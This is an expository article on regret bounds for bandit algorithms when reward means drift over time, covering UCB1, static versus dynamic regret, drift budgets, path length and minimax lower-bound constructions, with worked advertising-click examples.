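# Regret bounds for bandit algorithms in drifting environments

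## What does a regret bound promise when the environment drifts?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends partly on chance, but doesn't learn what reward the other options would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Trying an option to learn how good it is (exploration) loses reward when the option is poor, while always taking the option that looks best so far (exploitation) risks missing a better one. Large technology companies already use bandit algorithms to choose news stories, prices and advertisements, according to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*.

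The classical theory assumes that each option's average reward never changes, but in practice it often changes over time, which is called drift. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, give the example of an Apple advertisement that becomes more popular around the release of a new iPhone. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, add the examples of a seller setting prices while demand curves shift and patients whose response to a treatment evolves. A regret bound for a drifting environment is a theorem about how much reward an algorithm can lose, and its meaning depends on what the loss is measured against and how much drift the theorem allows.

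### The bandit model and the UCB rule

For example, a website might show each visitor one of K ads. Each ad is an arm, or action, and each visitor is a round. The number of visitors, T, is the horizon. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward of ad a in round t, written μₜ(a), is the probability that visitor t would click on it. The site never observes this probability, only whether the visitor clicks on the ad displayed.

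Suppose for the moment that the means stay fixed. After n displays of an ad, its observed click rate estimates its mean, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, limits the likely error. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a radius of √(2 ln T / n). The true mean lies within that distance of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. This range is called a confidence interval, and four times as many displays make it half as wide. Together the K intervals form a confidence set, the set of mean rewards that the data so far do not rule out at the chosen error probability.

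An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm picks the action that would pay most under the most favourable member of that set. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call the principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. With K separate ads, the most favourable case puts every mean at the top of its interval. So the site first shows each ad once, and from then on shows whichever ad has the largest value of

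observed click rate of a + √(2 ln t / nₜ(a)),

where nₜ(a) is the number of times the site has already shown ad a. This is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It has ln t where the radius above has ln T, so the site need not know the horizon in advance.

For example, after 1,000 visitors, ad A has had 800 displays and a click rate of 0.60, and ad B has had 200 displays and a click rate of 0.50 (real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic readable). The bonus terms are about 0.13 for A and 0.26 for B, so the totals are 0.73 and 0.76. The rule therefore shows B, despite its lower click rate, because 200 displays are too few to rule out that B is the better ad. If B's click rate stays at 0.50, its total falls below A's after about sixty more displays, and the site returns to A.

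### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward an algorithm loses against a benchmark. When the means are fixed the benchmark is obvious: show the best ad every time. When they move there are two candidates. Write aₜ for the ad the site shows in round t, and let all sums run from round 1 to round T:

Static regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

Dynamic regret = Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ) ]

Static regret compares the site with the single ad that is best over the whole horizon, while dynamic regret compares it with the best ad for each visitor. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum over ads is taken outside or inside the sum over visitors, and they give the same value in a fixed environment. Both add up mean rewards rather than actual clicks, so a lucky run of visitors does not lower them. Most theorems bound their expected value, which averages over the noise in the rewards and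 any random choices the algorithm makes.

Under drift, static regret can be zero while dynamic regret grows linearly with the horizon T. Suppose ad A has mean 0.8 and ad B has mean 0.2, and the two means swap after every hundred visitors, for 1,000 visitors in total. Each ad averages 0.5 over the whole period, so a site that ignores all feedback and shows A to everyone gets 500 expected clicks. Showing B to everyone would get the same number, so the site's static regret is zero. Showing the better ad each time would get 800, so its dynamic regret is 300, or 0.3T. The static benchmark is weak here, since a site that followed every swap would have a static regret of −300.

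Every total in the example stays the same if the ads trade places only once, after visitor 500, so the gap between the two benchmarks does not depend on frequent swaps. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) state in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that this gap can grow linearly with T, so small static regret does not guarantee small dynamic regret. From here on, "regret" without an adjective means dynamic regret.

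### Three measures of drift

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret small if the environment may change without limit. Suppose a coin toss before each visitor decided which of the two ads had mean 0.8 and which had mean 0.2. Past clicks would not help predict which ad was better for the next visitor, and every algorithm would lose 0.3 per round on average. Theorems about drift therefore restrict how much the environment may change.

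The restriction that Besbes and colleagues chose is the drift budget B. In each round, take the largest change in any ad's mean since the round before, and add these changes up. The environment is admissible if

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ(a) − μₜ₋₁(a)| ≤ B, with t running from 2 to T.

Papers also use V or Δ for this quantity or its limit. An older measure, the number of segments L, is one plus the number of times the means change, regardless of the size of the changes. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) defines both.

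The path length P measures drift in parametric models, usually linear ones. In a linear model, each ad has a known feature vector x, which might describe its topic, format or match with the visitor. The ad's mean reward is the inner product ⟨x, θₜ⟩, where θₜ is an unknown parameter vector shared by all the ads. P is the total distance θₜ moves, the sum of the Euclidean distances ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ between successive values.

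Two sequences of seven rounds show how the measures differ. To compute P, we treat the pair of click rates as the parameter vector, so ad A has the features (1, 0) and ad B has the features (0, 1). The column for the budget B gives the smallest budget that allows the sequence.

| | Mean of ad A, rounds 1 to 7 | Mean of ad B, rounds 1 to 7 | B | P | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
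| Slow slide | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 7 |

The jump is a single change of 0.6. The slide has six steps, and both ads move by 0.1 in each. The drift budget B counts only the largest movement per step, so it is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as for the jump. The path length P combines the two movements into √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 per step, or 0.85 in all. If the slide takes 7,000 rounds instead, with proportionally smaller steps, B and P stay the same but L becomes 7,000. Cheung and colleagues object to counting changes for this reason. A tiny change adds as much to the count as a large one, so an environment can change in every round and still have a total drift far below T.

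The measures constrain one another. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so no single change can exceed 1 and the total drift is at most L − 1. If the set of ads is fixed and their feature vectors have length at most 1, the total drift is also at most P, because an inner product cannot change by more than the parameter vector moves.

None of the three indicates when the change happens. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two ads whose means rise and fall in a wave. They compare a case where the changes are spread over the whole horizon with one where they all occur in the first third, using the same budget of 3 for both. Researchers disagree about whether total drift is the right quantity to limit.

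The bound also assumes an oblivious environment, in which the whole sequence of means is fixed in advance and does not react to the algorithm's choices. This assumption fails if users click an ad less because the site has shown it too often. Regret also becomes hard to interpret then, because an algorithm that had made the benchmark's choices would have faced different rewards from the ones used to score the benchmark, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out for static regret.

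### How to read a bound

The stationary problem, with fixed means, comes first because its best possible rate is known and the argument is short. An upper bound guarantees that one algorithm's regret stays below a certain level in every environment of some class. The argument for UCB1 uses ln T in the formula for simplicity and assumes that all the confidence intervals hold, an assumption that fails with probability at most 2/T². The displayed ad has the highest total, so its total is at least the best ad's mean. That total also exceeds the displayed ad's own mean by at most twice the radius. The loss in that round is therefore at most 2√(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of earlier displays of that ad. Applying this bound to the last time the site shows a given ad shows that the ad's whole contribution to regret is of order n × √(ln T / n) = √(n ln T). The displays of all K ads add up to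 T, and the sum of their contributions is largest when the ads share the displays equally, which gives a regret of order √(KT ln T).

A lower bound is a level of regret that every algorithm must meet or exceed in at least one environment in the class. Slivkins considers K ads, one with mean reward (1 + ε)/2 and the rest with mean reward 1/2. Telling the good ad from the others takes about 1/ε² displays of each. If ε is about √(K/T), each ad needs about T/K displays, which adds up to the whole horizon of T rounds. The algorithm then shows inferior ads in a constant fraction of rounds and loses ε/2 each time, so its regret is of order εT = √(KT).

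The minimax regret of a class of problems is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over that class. In the stationary case, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of √(ln T), and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an algorithm, MOSS, that removes this factor. The stationary minimax regret is therefore of order √(KT), which is the benchmark for what follows.

Papers often use soft-O notation, written Õ, to omit such logarithmic factors, so UCB1's regret becomes Õ(√(KT)). The omitted factor is not always negligible, since √(ln T) is about 3.7 at a million rounds. An order of growth also omits constant multipliers, so it shows how regret scales but does not predict the number of lost clicks.

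Dividing regret by T gives the average loss per round. With ten ads and 10,000 visitors, the bound √(KT) is about 316 clicks, ignoring constants, or 0.03 clicks per visitor. With a million visitors it is about 3,160, or 0.003 per visitor. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and it means the average loss tends to zero as T grows. In the example of the swapping ads, the average loss stays at 0.3 however long the site runs.

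A worst-case bound holds even for the least favourable environment in the class, so a particular site may have much lower regret. If the ads' means are fixed and well separated, UCB's regret grows only like ln T, but with a multiplier that increases without limit as the gap between the ads shrinks. The bound also limits only the total regret, not when it occurs. A regret of 3,160 over a million visitors could come from a tiny loss on every visitor or from the loss of a full click on each of 3,160 consecutive visitors.

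For drifting environments, the class consists of all those within the budget B, and the best achievable regret is of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3) for a fixed number of arms. Unlike in the stationary case, whether this regret is sublinear in T depends on how B grows with T. If B stays constant as T grows, the regret is sublinear, but the average change per round shrinks towards zero. A site whose click rates shift by the same amount every week has a budget proportional to T. Besbes and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret over the class with such a budget, so the guaranteed average loss does not fall to zero as the horizon grows.

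### Origins

Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933 with drug testing in mind, and Robbins gave it a general form in 1952. Lai and Robbins introduced the upper confidence bound in 1985 (Ren and Zhang, 2024, *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*). Work on changing rewards began separately. In the late 1980s Whittle proposed the restless bandit, in which the state of a project evolves whether or not anyone works on it (Weber and Weiss, 1990, *On an index policy for restless bandits*). Whittle's projects change according to a random process that the decision-maker knows, so the hard part is computing a good policy. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2026) reviews the large literature that followed. For rewards that change in unknown ways, Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB in 2006, which gives older rewards less weight. *On Upper-Confidence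 Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) added sliding-window UCB, which averages only the most recent rounds, and proved regret bounds for both methods when the means stay constant between abrupt changes. These bounds depend on the number of changes. In 2014 Besbes, Gur and Zeevi replaced that count with the budget, an idea from their work on stochastic optimisation, so that the same theory covered both slow, continuous drift and sudden jumps.

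## What does drift cost an algorithm that assumes a fixed environment?

In a fixed environment, more displays of an ad bring its observed click rate closer to the true one. Under drift, more displays still reduce the noise in the estimate, but the click rate being estimated may have since changed. As a result, a single change can make UCB1's lost reward grow almost in proportion to the horizon.

### Confidence intervals that go stale

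Suppose a site shows one ad to 100,000 visitors in a row while its true click rate falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.5. At the end, the observed click rate is about 0.55, the average of the true rates over the run. UCB1's radius, √(2 ln t / n), is about 0.015 by then, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.535 to 0.565 and excludes the current rate of 0.5. This miss is almost certain, even though its nominal probability is 2/t⁴, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

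Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the samples to share one mean, so the interval very probably does contain the average of the ad's past means. The mistake is treating it as an interval for the present mean. The estimate's error consists of noise, which shrinks as displays accumulate, and bias, which is the difference between the average of the past means and the current mean and need not shrink. The radius covers only the noise. It depends on t and n alone, so no pattern in the clicks can widen it. In this example the bias overtakes the radius after about 44,000 displays, when both are about 0.022, and the interval then keeps narrowing around the wrong value.

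Linear models have the same problem. LinUCB, the linear counterpart of UCB1, fits the parameter vector θ to all past rewards by least squares and uses an ellipsoid around the estimate as its confidence set. Russac, Vernade and Cappé point out in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) that under drift, such an ellipsoid contains with high probability a combination of past parameter vectors, weighted by the actions the algorithm chose, but need not contain the current θₜ. This is true even of their own algorithm, which discounts old data.

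### A worked example with UCB1

Suppose a website shows each of a million visitors one of two ads. Ad A has a click rate of 0.5 for the first 500,000 visitors and 0.1 for the rest, while ad B's rate stays at 0.3. The total drift is 0.4, and it happens in one step. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the random clicks with their expected number.

UCB1 does well in the first half. It shows ad B just often enough to keep the two totals level. At visitor 500,000, 2 ln t is 26.2 and ad A's bonus is 0.007, so ad B's bonus must be about 0.207. UCB1 has therefore shown ad B 26.2 / 0.207² ≈ 610 times, losing an average of 0.2 clicks each time, for a regret of 122.

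Then ad A drops, with about 499,390 displays behind it. After m more displays its observed click rate is

0.1 + 0.4 × 499,390 / (499,390 + m),

which falls to 0.3 only when m reaches 499,390, almost the whole of the second half. Ad B has the larger bonus, so the site moves towards it somewhat earlier, but slowly.

| Visitors so far | Observed click rate of ad A | Displays of ad B | Regret so far |
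|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.500 | 610 | 120 |
| 600,000 | 0.434 | 1,350 | 20,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.387 | 3,120 | 39,600 |
| 800,000 | 0.352 | 8,050 | 58,600 |
| 900,000 | 0.328 | 24,200 | 75,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.315 | 69,000 | 86,400 |

The site shows ad A to about 432,000 of the last 500,000 visitors. At the end, its confidence interval for ad A is 0.309 to 0.320, three times the true rate. If the site had discarded its data and restarted UCB1 at the drop, regret in the second half would have been about the same as in the first, for a total of about 244.

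With the drop again at the halfway point, the same calculation gives a regret of about 7,700 for 100,000 visitors and 927,000 for ten million. The average loss per visitor rises from 0.077 to 0.086 to 0.093, approaching 0.1, although the total drift is always 0.4.

Static regret does not reveal the problem. Showing either ad to all one million visitors would earn 300,000 clicks, and UCB1 earns about 313,600, so its static regret is about −13,600.

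### When the neglected ad improves

Now suppose ad A stays at 0.5 while ad B rises from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through. The estimate for ad A remains correct, but the estimate for ad B is out of date, and the site can discover this only by showing ad B.

UCB1 rarely shows ad B once it rates that ad as inferior. In a fixed environment, it shows an inferior ad to roughly 2 ln t / Δ² of the first t visitors, where Δ is the gap between the two ads' mean rewards. With a gap of 0.2, that is 50 ln t, so t must grow by about 2% before UCB1 shows the ad again. After 500,000 visitors, tests of ad B are therefore about 10,000 visitors apart on average, and the interval grows in proportion to t.

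Once the site does test ad B, it can recover quickly because ad B's record is short. A click raises ad B's observed rate by about 0.0011, while the extra display lowers its bonus by only about 0.0002, so its total rises and the site shows it again at once. If the visitor doesn't click, the total falls, and the site may not test ad B again for nearly 30,000 visitors. By a rough calculation, the site loses several thousand clicks on average because of the delay, far fewer than the 86,400 it lost when ad A got worse.

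The two failures have different causes. When ad A gets worse, the site sees the evidence at every display but dilutes it with half a million old observations. A better formula would fix this, usually by forgetting old data. No formula can detect an improvement in ad B, because the data contain no evidence of it. The site would have to test ad B more often, which loses reward whenever ad B has not changed.

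### Low stationary regret means slow detection

A theorem extends this cost beyond UCB1. Garivier and Moulines proved a version in 2008, and Theorem 31.2 in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook gives a simpler one, which Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021) prove in full in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*. For any algorithm whose regret R on two arms with fixed means Δ apart grows more slowly than T, and for large enough T, there is another environment in which the algorithm's regret is at least T/(22R). That environment changes at most twice, and the arms' means are never closer than Δ.

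The proof counts test pulls:

1. Each pull of the inferior arm costs Δ, so the algorithm pulls it about N = R/Δ times.
2. Cut the horizon into about 2Δ²N = 2ΔR blocks of equal length. In at least one block, the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm is no more than the average over blocks, 1/(2Δ²).
3. Build the second environment by raising the inferior arm's mean by 2Δ during that block only, so that it becomes the better arm by Δ.
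4. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1, and against such noise 1/(2Δ²) pulls are too few to reveal a shift of 2Δ reliably. With a probability that doesn't depend on T, the algorithm carries on as before and misses most of the block.
5. The block lasts T/(2ΔR) rounds and each missed round costs at least Δ, which gives a loss of order T/R.

The choice of block depends on the algorithm's average behaviour, not on its actual run, so the environment is still oblivious.

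With the two ads at 0.5 and 0.3, UCB1 shows ad B about 656 times over a million visitors in a fixed environment, for a regret of 131. The proof divides the horizon into 53 blocks of about 18,900 visitors, with about twelve displays of ad B in each, and raises ad B's click rate to 0.7 in one block. If UCB1 missed that change entirely, it would lose about 3,800 clicks. The theorem guarantees a loss of only about 350 because it allows for the chance that UCB1 detects the change. Clicks are also less noisy than the theorem assumes, so a real site would detect the change more easily. The result is more useful for showing how the loss scales with T than for estimating its size at a particular horizon.

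Garivier and Moulines place the improved block at random instead of where the algorithm tests least, and still obtain a loss of order T/R, where R is the algorithm's stationary regret. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the change coming at the worst moment. For UCB, whose regret on fixed, separated means grows like ln T, the loss is at least of order T/ln T. They also conclude that no algorithm can keep both its stationary regret and its regret after such a change below order √T. An algorithm that accepts a stationary regret of order √T, about 1,000 clicks in a million ignoring constants, avoids the T/ln T loss, but it loses those clicks to testing even if nothing ever changes.

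Noise makes detection slower, but the tradeoff exists without it. Zhang considers arms with no randomness, where one pull is enough to reveal an improvement. One of two arms always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1/2 − g but may at some point jump to 1/2 + g. If an algorithm's stationary regret r is at most half of what it would lose by always choosing the worse arm, then it must lose at least about g²T / (8(r + g)) for some time of the jump. Zhang also finds the best achievable tradeoff for this family, up to constant factors.

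Wei, Hong and Lu show in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that bandit regret must grow with T even when the number of changes, the total drift and the total variance of the rewards all stay constant. The difficulty comes from missing feedback, since an algorithm that saw every arm's reward in every round could keep its regret constant if the number of changes and the total variance were constant.

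### Simulations of stationary algorithms under drift

Garivier and Moulines ran UCB1, with a bonus half the size of the one used above, on three arms over 10,000 rounds. Two arms had fixed means of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a mean of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB1 was the best of the four algorithms at first, and it switched to the third arm very quickly when that arm improved, because it had pulled the arm few times and the arm's interval was still wide. After round 5,000 it took a very long time to return to the first arm. As with ad A, after about 2,000 pulls at 0.9, it takes 8,000 more at 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The first arm's bonus shortens the wait somewhat. Discounted and sliding-window UCB lost much less time at both changes. In a second test, with one arm fixed at 0.5 and the other moving smoothly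 between 0.1 and 0.9, both forgetting algorithms followed the cycles and UCB1 did not.

Jones and colleagues ran standard UCB on two arms. One arm gave all the reward in the first half of the run, and the other gave all of it in the second half. After the switch, UCB soon had an accurate estimate for the arm that improved but not for the one that got worse, and regret kept climbing.

For linear models, Russac and colleagues compared LinUCB with two versions that forget old data, one by discounting and the other with a sliding window, and with dLinUCB, which starts a new model when it detects a change. In the first experiment, θ had two coordinates and jumped three times in the first 3,000 of 6,000 rounds, for a path length P of 5.4. LinUCB's regret grew linearly for long periods after the last jump. Detection did not solve the problem, since over 100 runs dLinUCB detected the first jump 95%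 of the time, the second never and the third 6% of the time.

In the second experiment, θ moved slowly along a quarter circle for 3,000 rounds, a path length of 1.57, and then stayed fixed for 3,000 more. LinUCB tracked θ better than in the first experiment, though its estimate still lagged. dLinUCB detected no change and performed the same as LinUCB.

Their third experiment used features from 30 days of Criteo advertising traffic, reduced to 50 dimensions, with simulated rewards. At round 4,000 they reversed the sign of 60% of the coordinates of θ. Before the reversal, LinUCB did better than the forgetting versions because it used all the data. Afterwards, LinUCB accumulated a large regret, and the forgetting versions recovered much faster.

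The algorithms that forget had an advantage in these comparisons that they would lack on a real site, where the number of changes and the path length are unknown. Garivier and Moulines tuned the parameters to the horizon and the number of changes, and in the two-dimensional experiments Russac and colleagues tuned theirs to the horizon and the path length. The changes were also large, so the experiments don't show how much drift a stationary algorithm can tolerate.

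### How much drift is harmless

A short calculation gives a tolerance. If the total drift is at most B, every past mean of an ad lies within B of its current mean, and so does any average of those past means. The bias is therefore at most B, and the observed click rate is within the radius plus B of the current rate. (Zhang uses a similar inequality with an allowance of 3B, which also covers later rounds.)

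Now repeat the argument for UCB1's regret with this extra error. The best ad's total is at least its current mean minus B. The displayed ad has the highest total, and that total exceeds its own current mean by at most twice the radius plus B. The loss in the round is therefore at most twice the radius plus 2B. Summed over all rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

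√(KT) + TB.

The first term is the regret from learning in a fixed environment. The drift term, TB, is smaller as long as B is below √(K/T). With ten ads and a million visitors, that threshold is about 0.003, so click rates can move by a total of about 0.3 percentage points over the whole period before the drift term becomes the larger one. At the threshold, both terms are about 3,160 clicks. If B is 0.1, the drift term is 100,000 clicks. The bound covers the worst case, so it can be far higher than the actual regret. In the example of ad A's drop, TB is 400,000 and the actual regret is 86,400. But the example also shows that regret can grow in proportion to T when B is fixed.

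A site can't easily check whether it is below the threshold. Detecting a change of 0.003 in one ad takes on the order of 1/0.003² displays, or about 100,000. If ten ads split a million visitors equally, that is all the displays each ad gets. An ad that the site has mostly stopped showing will get far fewer.

For linear models, the known tolerance for drift is much smaller. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* that LinUCB without forgetting keeps its usual regret guarantee, of order d√T for a parameter vector with d coordinates, when the path length is below √d/T. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 0.000003, a thousandth of the threshold for ten separate ads. The threshold is smaller because their bound on the estimation error multiplies the drift by a factor of order √(dT), while the argument for separate ads multiplies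 it by 1. They could not tell whether their weaker regret guarantee under drift was due to the algorithm or only to the analysis.

For separate arms, the threshold √(K/T) also appears in Zhang's formula for the minimax regret. When the rewards are as noisy as the model allows, the drift term overtakes the stationary term √(KT) at about that value of B. Below it, forgetting can improve the order of the worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors. Above it, even the best algorithm's worst-case regret grows with drift, but like B^(1/3) instead of B. With ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 0.1, that is about 10,000 lost clicks, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 in the bound for UCB1.

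## How low can regret be for a given drift budget?

The figure of 10,000 clicks for ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 0.1 comes from a lower bound that Besbes and colleagues proved in 2014. The bound applies to every algorithm, including one that knows the budget and discards old data at the right moments. The proof uses environments in which the best ad keeps changing and its advantage is too small for any algorithm to identify it reliably before the next change.

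### The block construction

Besbes and colleagues take a hard case like Slivkins's, with one slightly better ad among K, and repeat it many times with a new best ad each time:

1. Cut the T rounds into blocks of H rounds each.
2. At the start of each block, pick one ad at random, independently of all earlier blocks. Its click rate is 1/2 + ε for the whole block, and every other ad's is 1/2. Because the picks are independent, nothing an algorithm learns in one block helps it in the next.
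3. Choose ε too small to detect within a block. As in Slivkins's case, detection takes about 1/ε² displays of each ad, which fill the whole block if ε is about √(K/H).
4. Count the regret. The algorithm loses about εH = √(KH) per block, as in the stationary problem. Over T/H blocks that makes T√(K/H), which is larger the shorter the blocks are.
5. Count the drift. When the good ad changes, one click rate falls by ε and another rises by ε. The budget counts only the largest movement, so each change adds ε, and the total is at most (T/H) × √(K/H) = √K × T/H^(3/2).
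6. Solve for H. The shortest blocks that keep this total within B have length H = K^(1/3) (T/B)^(2/3). With that length, the regret T√(K/H) equals (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With ten ads, a million visitors and a drift budget of 0.1, there are ten blocks of 100,000 visitors, and the best ad in each block has an advantage of 0.01. An algorithm loses about 1,000 clicks per block, or about 10,000 in all. The nine changes between blocks add up to a drift of at most 0.09, which is within the budget.

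Step 3 needs more argument, since an algorithm might use a cleverer test than comparing click rates. Zhang gives a version with explicit constants. In a block where all K ads have a click rate of 1/2, the algorithm shows the average ad n = H/K times. If one ad is then given an advantage of ε, the share of the block that any algorithm spends on it rises by at most about 2ε√n, because so few displays carry little information about ε. When ε is √(K/H)/8, the rise is at most 1/4. The algorithm therefore shows the good ad in at most 1/K + 1/4 ≤ 3/4 of the rounds on average, and it loses at least εH/4 per block.

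With these constants, the regret is at least one sixteenth of (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from rounding. In the example, the blocks shrink to 25,000 visitors and the advantage to 0.0025. The proven minimum regret is then 625 clicks, compared with the 10,000 given by the order of growth alone, which leaves out the constant.

The proof bounds the average regret over the random picks. For any given algorithm, at least one fixed sequence of picks must have at least the average regret, so the environment is still oblivious. Zhang points out the argument also holds if the algorithm knows in advance when each block begins. The loss therefore comes from having to learn again which ad is best, rather than from failing to notice changes, which caused the loss when UCB1 kept showing ad A.

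Besbes and colleagues state the theorem for budgets between 1/K and T/K, which is 0.1 to 100,000 for ten ads and a million visitors. At the upper end the formula equals T, the largest possible regret, since an algorithm can lose at most one click per round. The construction also works for smaller budgets, down to the threshold of about √(K/T) found for UCB1. At that threshold, a single block fills the whole horizon and the formula equals the stationary regret √(KT). Algorithms that forget old data come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound, so the minimax regret is of order (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to those factors.

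### What the exponents mean

The unavoidable regret grows with the cube root of the drift budget, so an eightfold budget only doubles it. In the example, raising B from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the regret from 10,000 clicks to 20,000. Halving the regret would require an eighth of the drift. Regret also grows with the cube root of the number of ads, so eight times as many ads would double it too.

Regret grows with the horizon to the power 2/3. If the site runs eight times as long with the same total drift, regret grows fourfold and the average loss per visitor halves. In a stationary environment, regret would grow by a factor of only 2.8 and the average loss would fall to about a third.

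Regret therefore grows faster than √T even if the budget stays constant as the horizon grows. Besbes and colleagues explain this by the large number of changes in the hard environments. With ten ads and a budget of 0.1, the hard environment for a million visitors has ten blocks and an advantage of 0.01. For a billion visitors, it has a hundred blocks and an advantage of 0.001. A longer horizon would let an algorithm detect an advantage of 0.01 easily, but it also leaves room for more changes, each smaller, within the same budget. If the number of changes stays fixed as T grows, regret of order √T is possible.

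If the drift budget B grows with the horizon T like T^β, the minimax regret grows like T^((2+β)/3). With β = 1/2 the exponent is 5/6. With β = 1 the regret is linear, because the average loss per round is of order (K × B/T)^(1/3), which depends on the number of ads K and the average drift per round B/T but not separately on T. A site whose click rates drift by 0.1 per million visitors loses on the order of 0.01 clicks per visitor on average, whether it has had one million visitors or ten million.

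Rewards that follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, have a total drift proportional to T. Suppose each ad's click rate takes a random step after every visitor, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and bounces back whenever it reaches 0 or 1. Many steps cancel out, so the rate usually moves only about 0.03 over a thousand visitors. But the drift budget includes the size of every step. Steps average about 0.0008 in size, so the total for one ad is about 800 over a million visitors and 8,000 over ten million.

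Besbes and colleagues connect their theorem to a 2008 result by Slivkins and Upfal, who found linear regret for Brownian rewards. The theorem alone doesn't prove that result, because it concerns the worst sequence within a budget, and a typical Brownian path may be much easier. Regret grows linearly in the Brownian case because observations become outdated at a steady rate as the click rates change, so the algorithm's estimates of the current rates eventually stop improving. After that, it keeps making mistakes when two ads have similar click rates, and its average loss per visitor stays about the same.

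### When a count of changes gives a better bound

The same construction gives a lower bound in terms of L, the number of segments. If the horizon is split into L blocks of T/L rounds and the total drift is unrestricted, each block adds regret of about √(KT/L). The total is L × √(KT/L) = √(KLT), provided each block has at least K rounds. Restarting MOSS at each change would achieve this order if the change times were given, and algorithms given only L achieve it up to logarithmic factors.

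Either bound can be smaller. On the site with two ads and a million visitors, ad A's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while ad B's stays at 0.3. The fall happens in a single step in one environment and is spread evenly over all the visitors in the other. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Fall in ad A's click rate | L | √(KLT) | B | (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 9,300 |
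| Steady slide | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.4 | 9,300 |

For the single step, the bound based on L is less than a quarter of the bound based on B. For the slide, the bound based on L is more than one click per visitor, so it guarantees nothing, while the bound based on B stays the same.

The two formulas are equal when L is (B²T/K)^(1/3), about 43 in this example, which is also the number of blocks in the hard environment for the budget B. An environment with fewer segments can't be as hard as the budget allows, and knowing L then gives a better guarantee. If an environment satisfies both limits, the smaller formula applies. No algorithm can improve on its order, because a hard environment with L or (B²T/K)^(1/3) blocks, whichever is fewer, satisfies both limits.

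### The same argument for linear rewards

In a linear model, the algorithm learns a parameter vector θ with d coordinates instead of K separate means. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) repeats the block construction with the path length P in place of B. The algorithm can choose any vector of length at most 1 as its action. Within a block, θ is fixed and each of its coordinates is ±½√(d/H), so the algorithm has to learn d signs.

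An action of length 1 that tests all the coordinates equally has entries of size 1/√d, so a single sign shifts the mean reward by only 1/(2√H) in either direction. Averaging H rewards, each with noise of about 1, leaves an error of about 1/√H, so the block is too short to learn most signs reliably. The best action points along θ and gives a mean reward of d/(2√H) per round. An algorithm that gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong loses a constant fraction of this reward, so its regret is of order d√H per block and dT/√H over the horizon.

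At the end of a block all d signs may flip, and θ then moves a distance of d/√H. The path length is therefore at most (T/H) × d/√H = dT/H^(3/2). Setting this equal to P gives H = (dT/P)^(2/3), and the regret is of order

d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Drift and horizon have the same exponents as before because the argument has the same form. In both cases, a stationary block of H rounds adds c√H to the regret and the change at its end adds c/√H to the drift, where c is √K for separate ads and d for linear rewards. Solving for H gives a total regret of c^(2/3) T^(2/3) times the cube root of the drift.

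With ten coordinates, a path length of 0.1 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 21,500, roughly twice the figure for ten separate ads with a budget of 0.1. Cheung and colleagues state the theorem for every horizon of at least d rounds, but their construction works only for a limited range of P. If P is below about d/√T, which is 0.01 in this example, the blocks would have to be longer than the horizon, and the lower bound that applies is the stationary one, of order d√T. If P is much above T/d², θ becomes so long that the mean rewards fall outside the range from −1 to 1 that the model assumes.

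The lower bound does not show whether any algorithm can achieve regret of this order. This question was harder to settle for linear models than for separate ads.

### A formula for every budget and noise level

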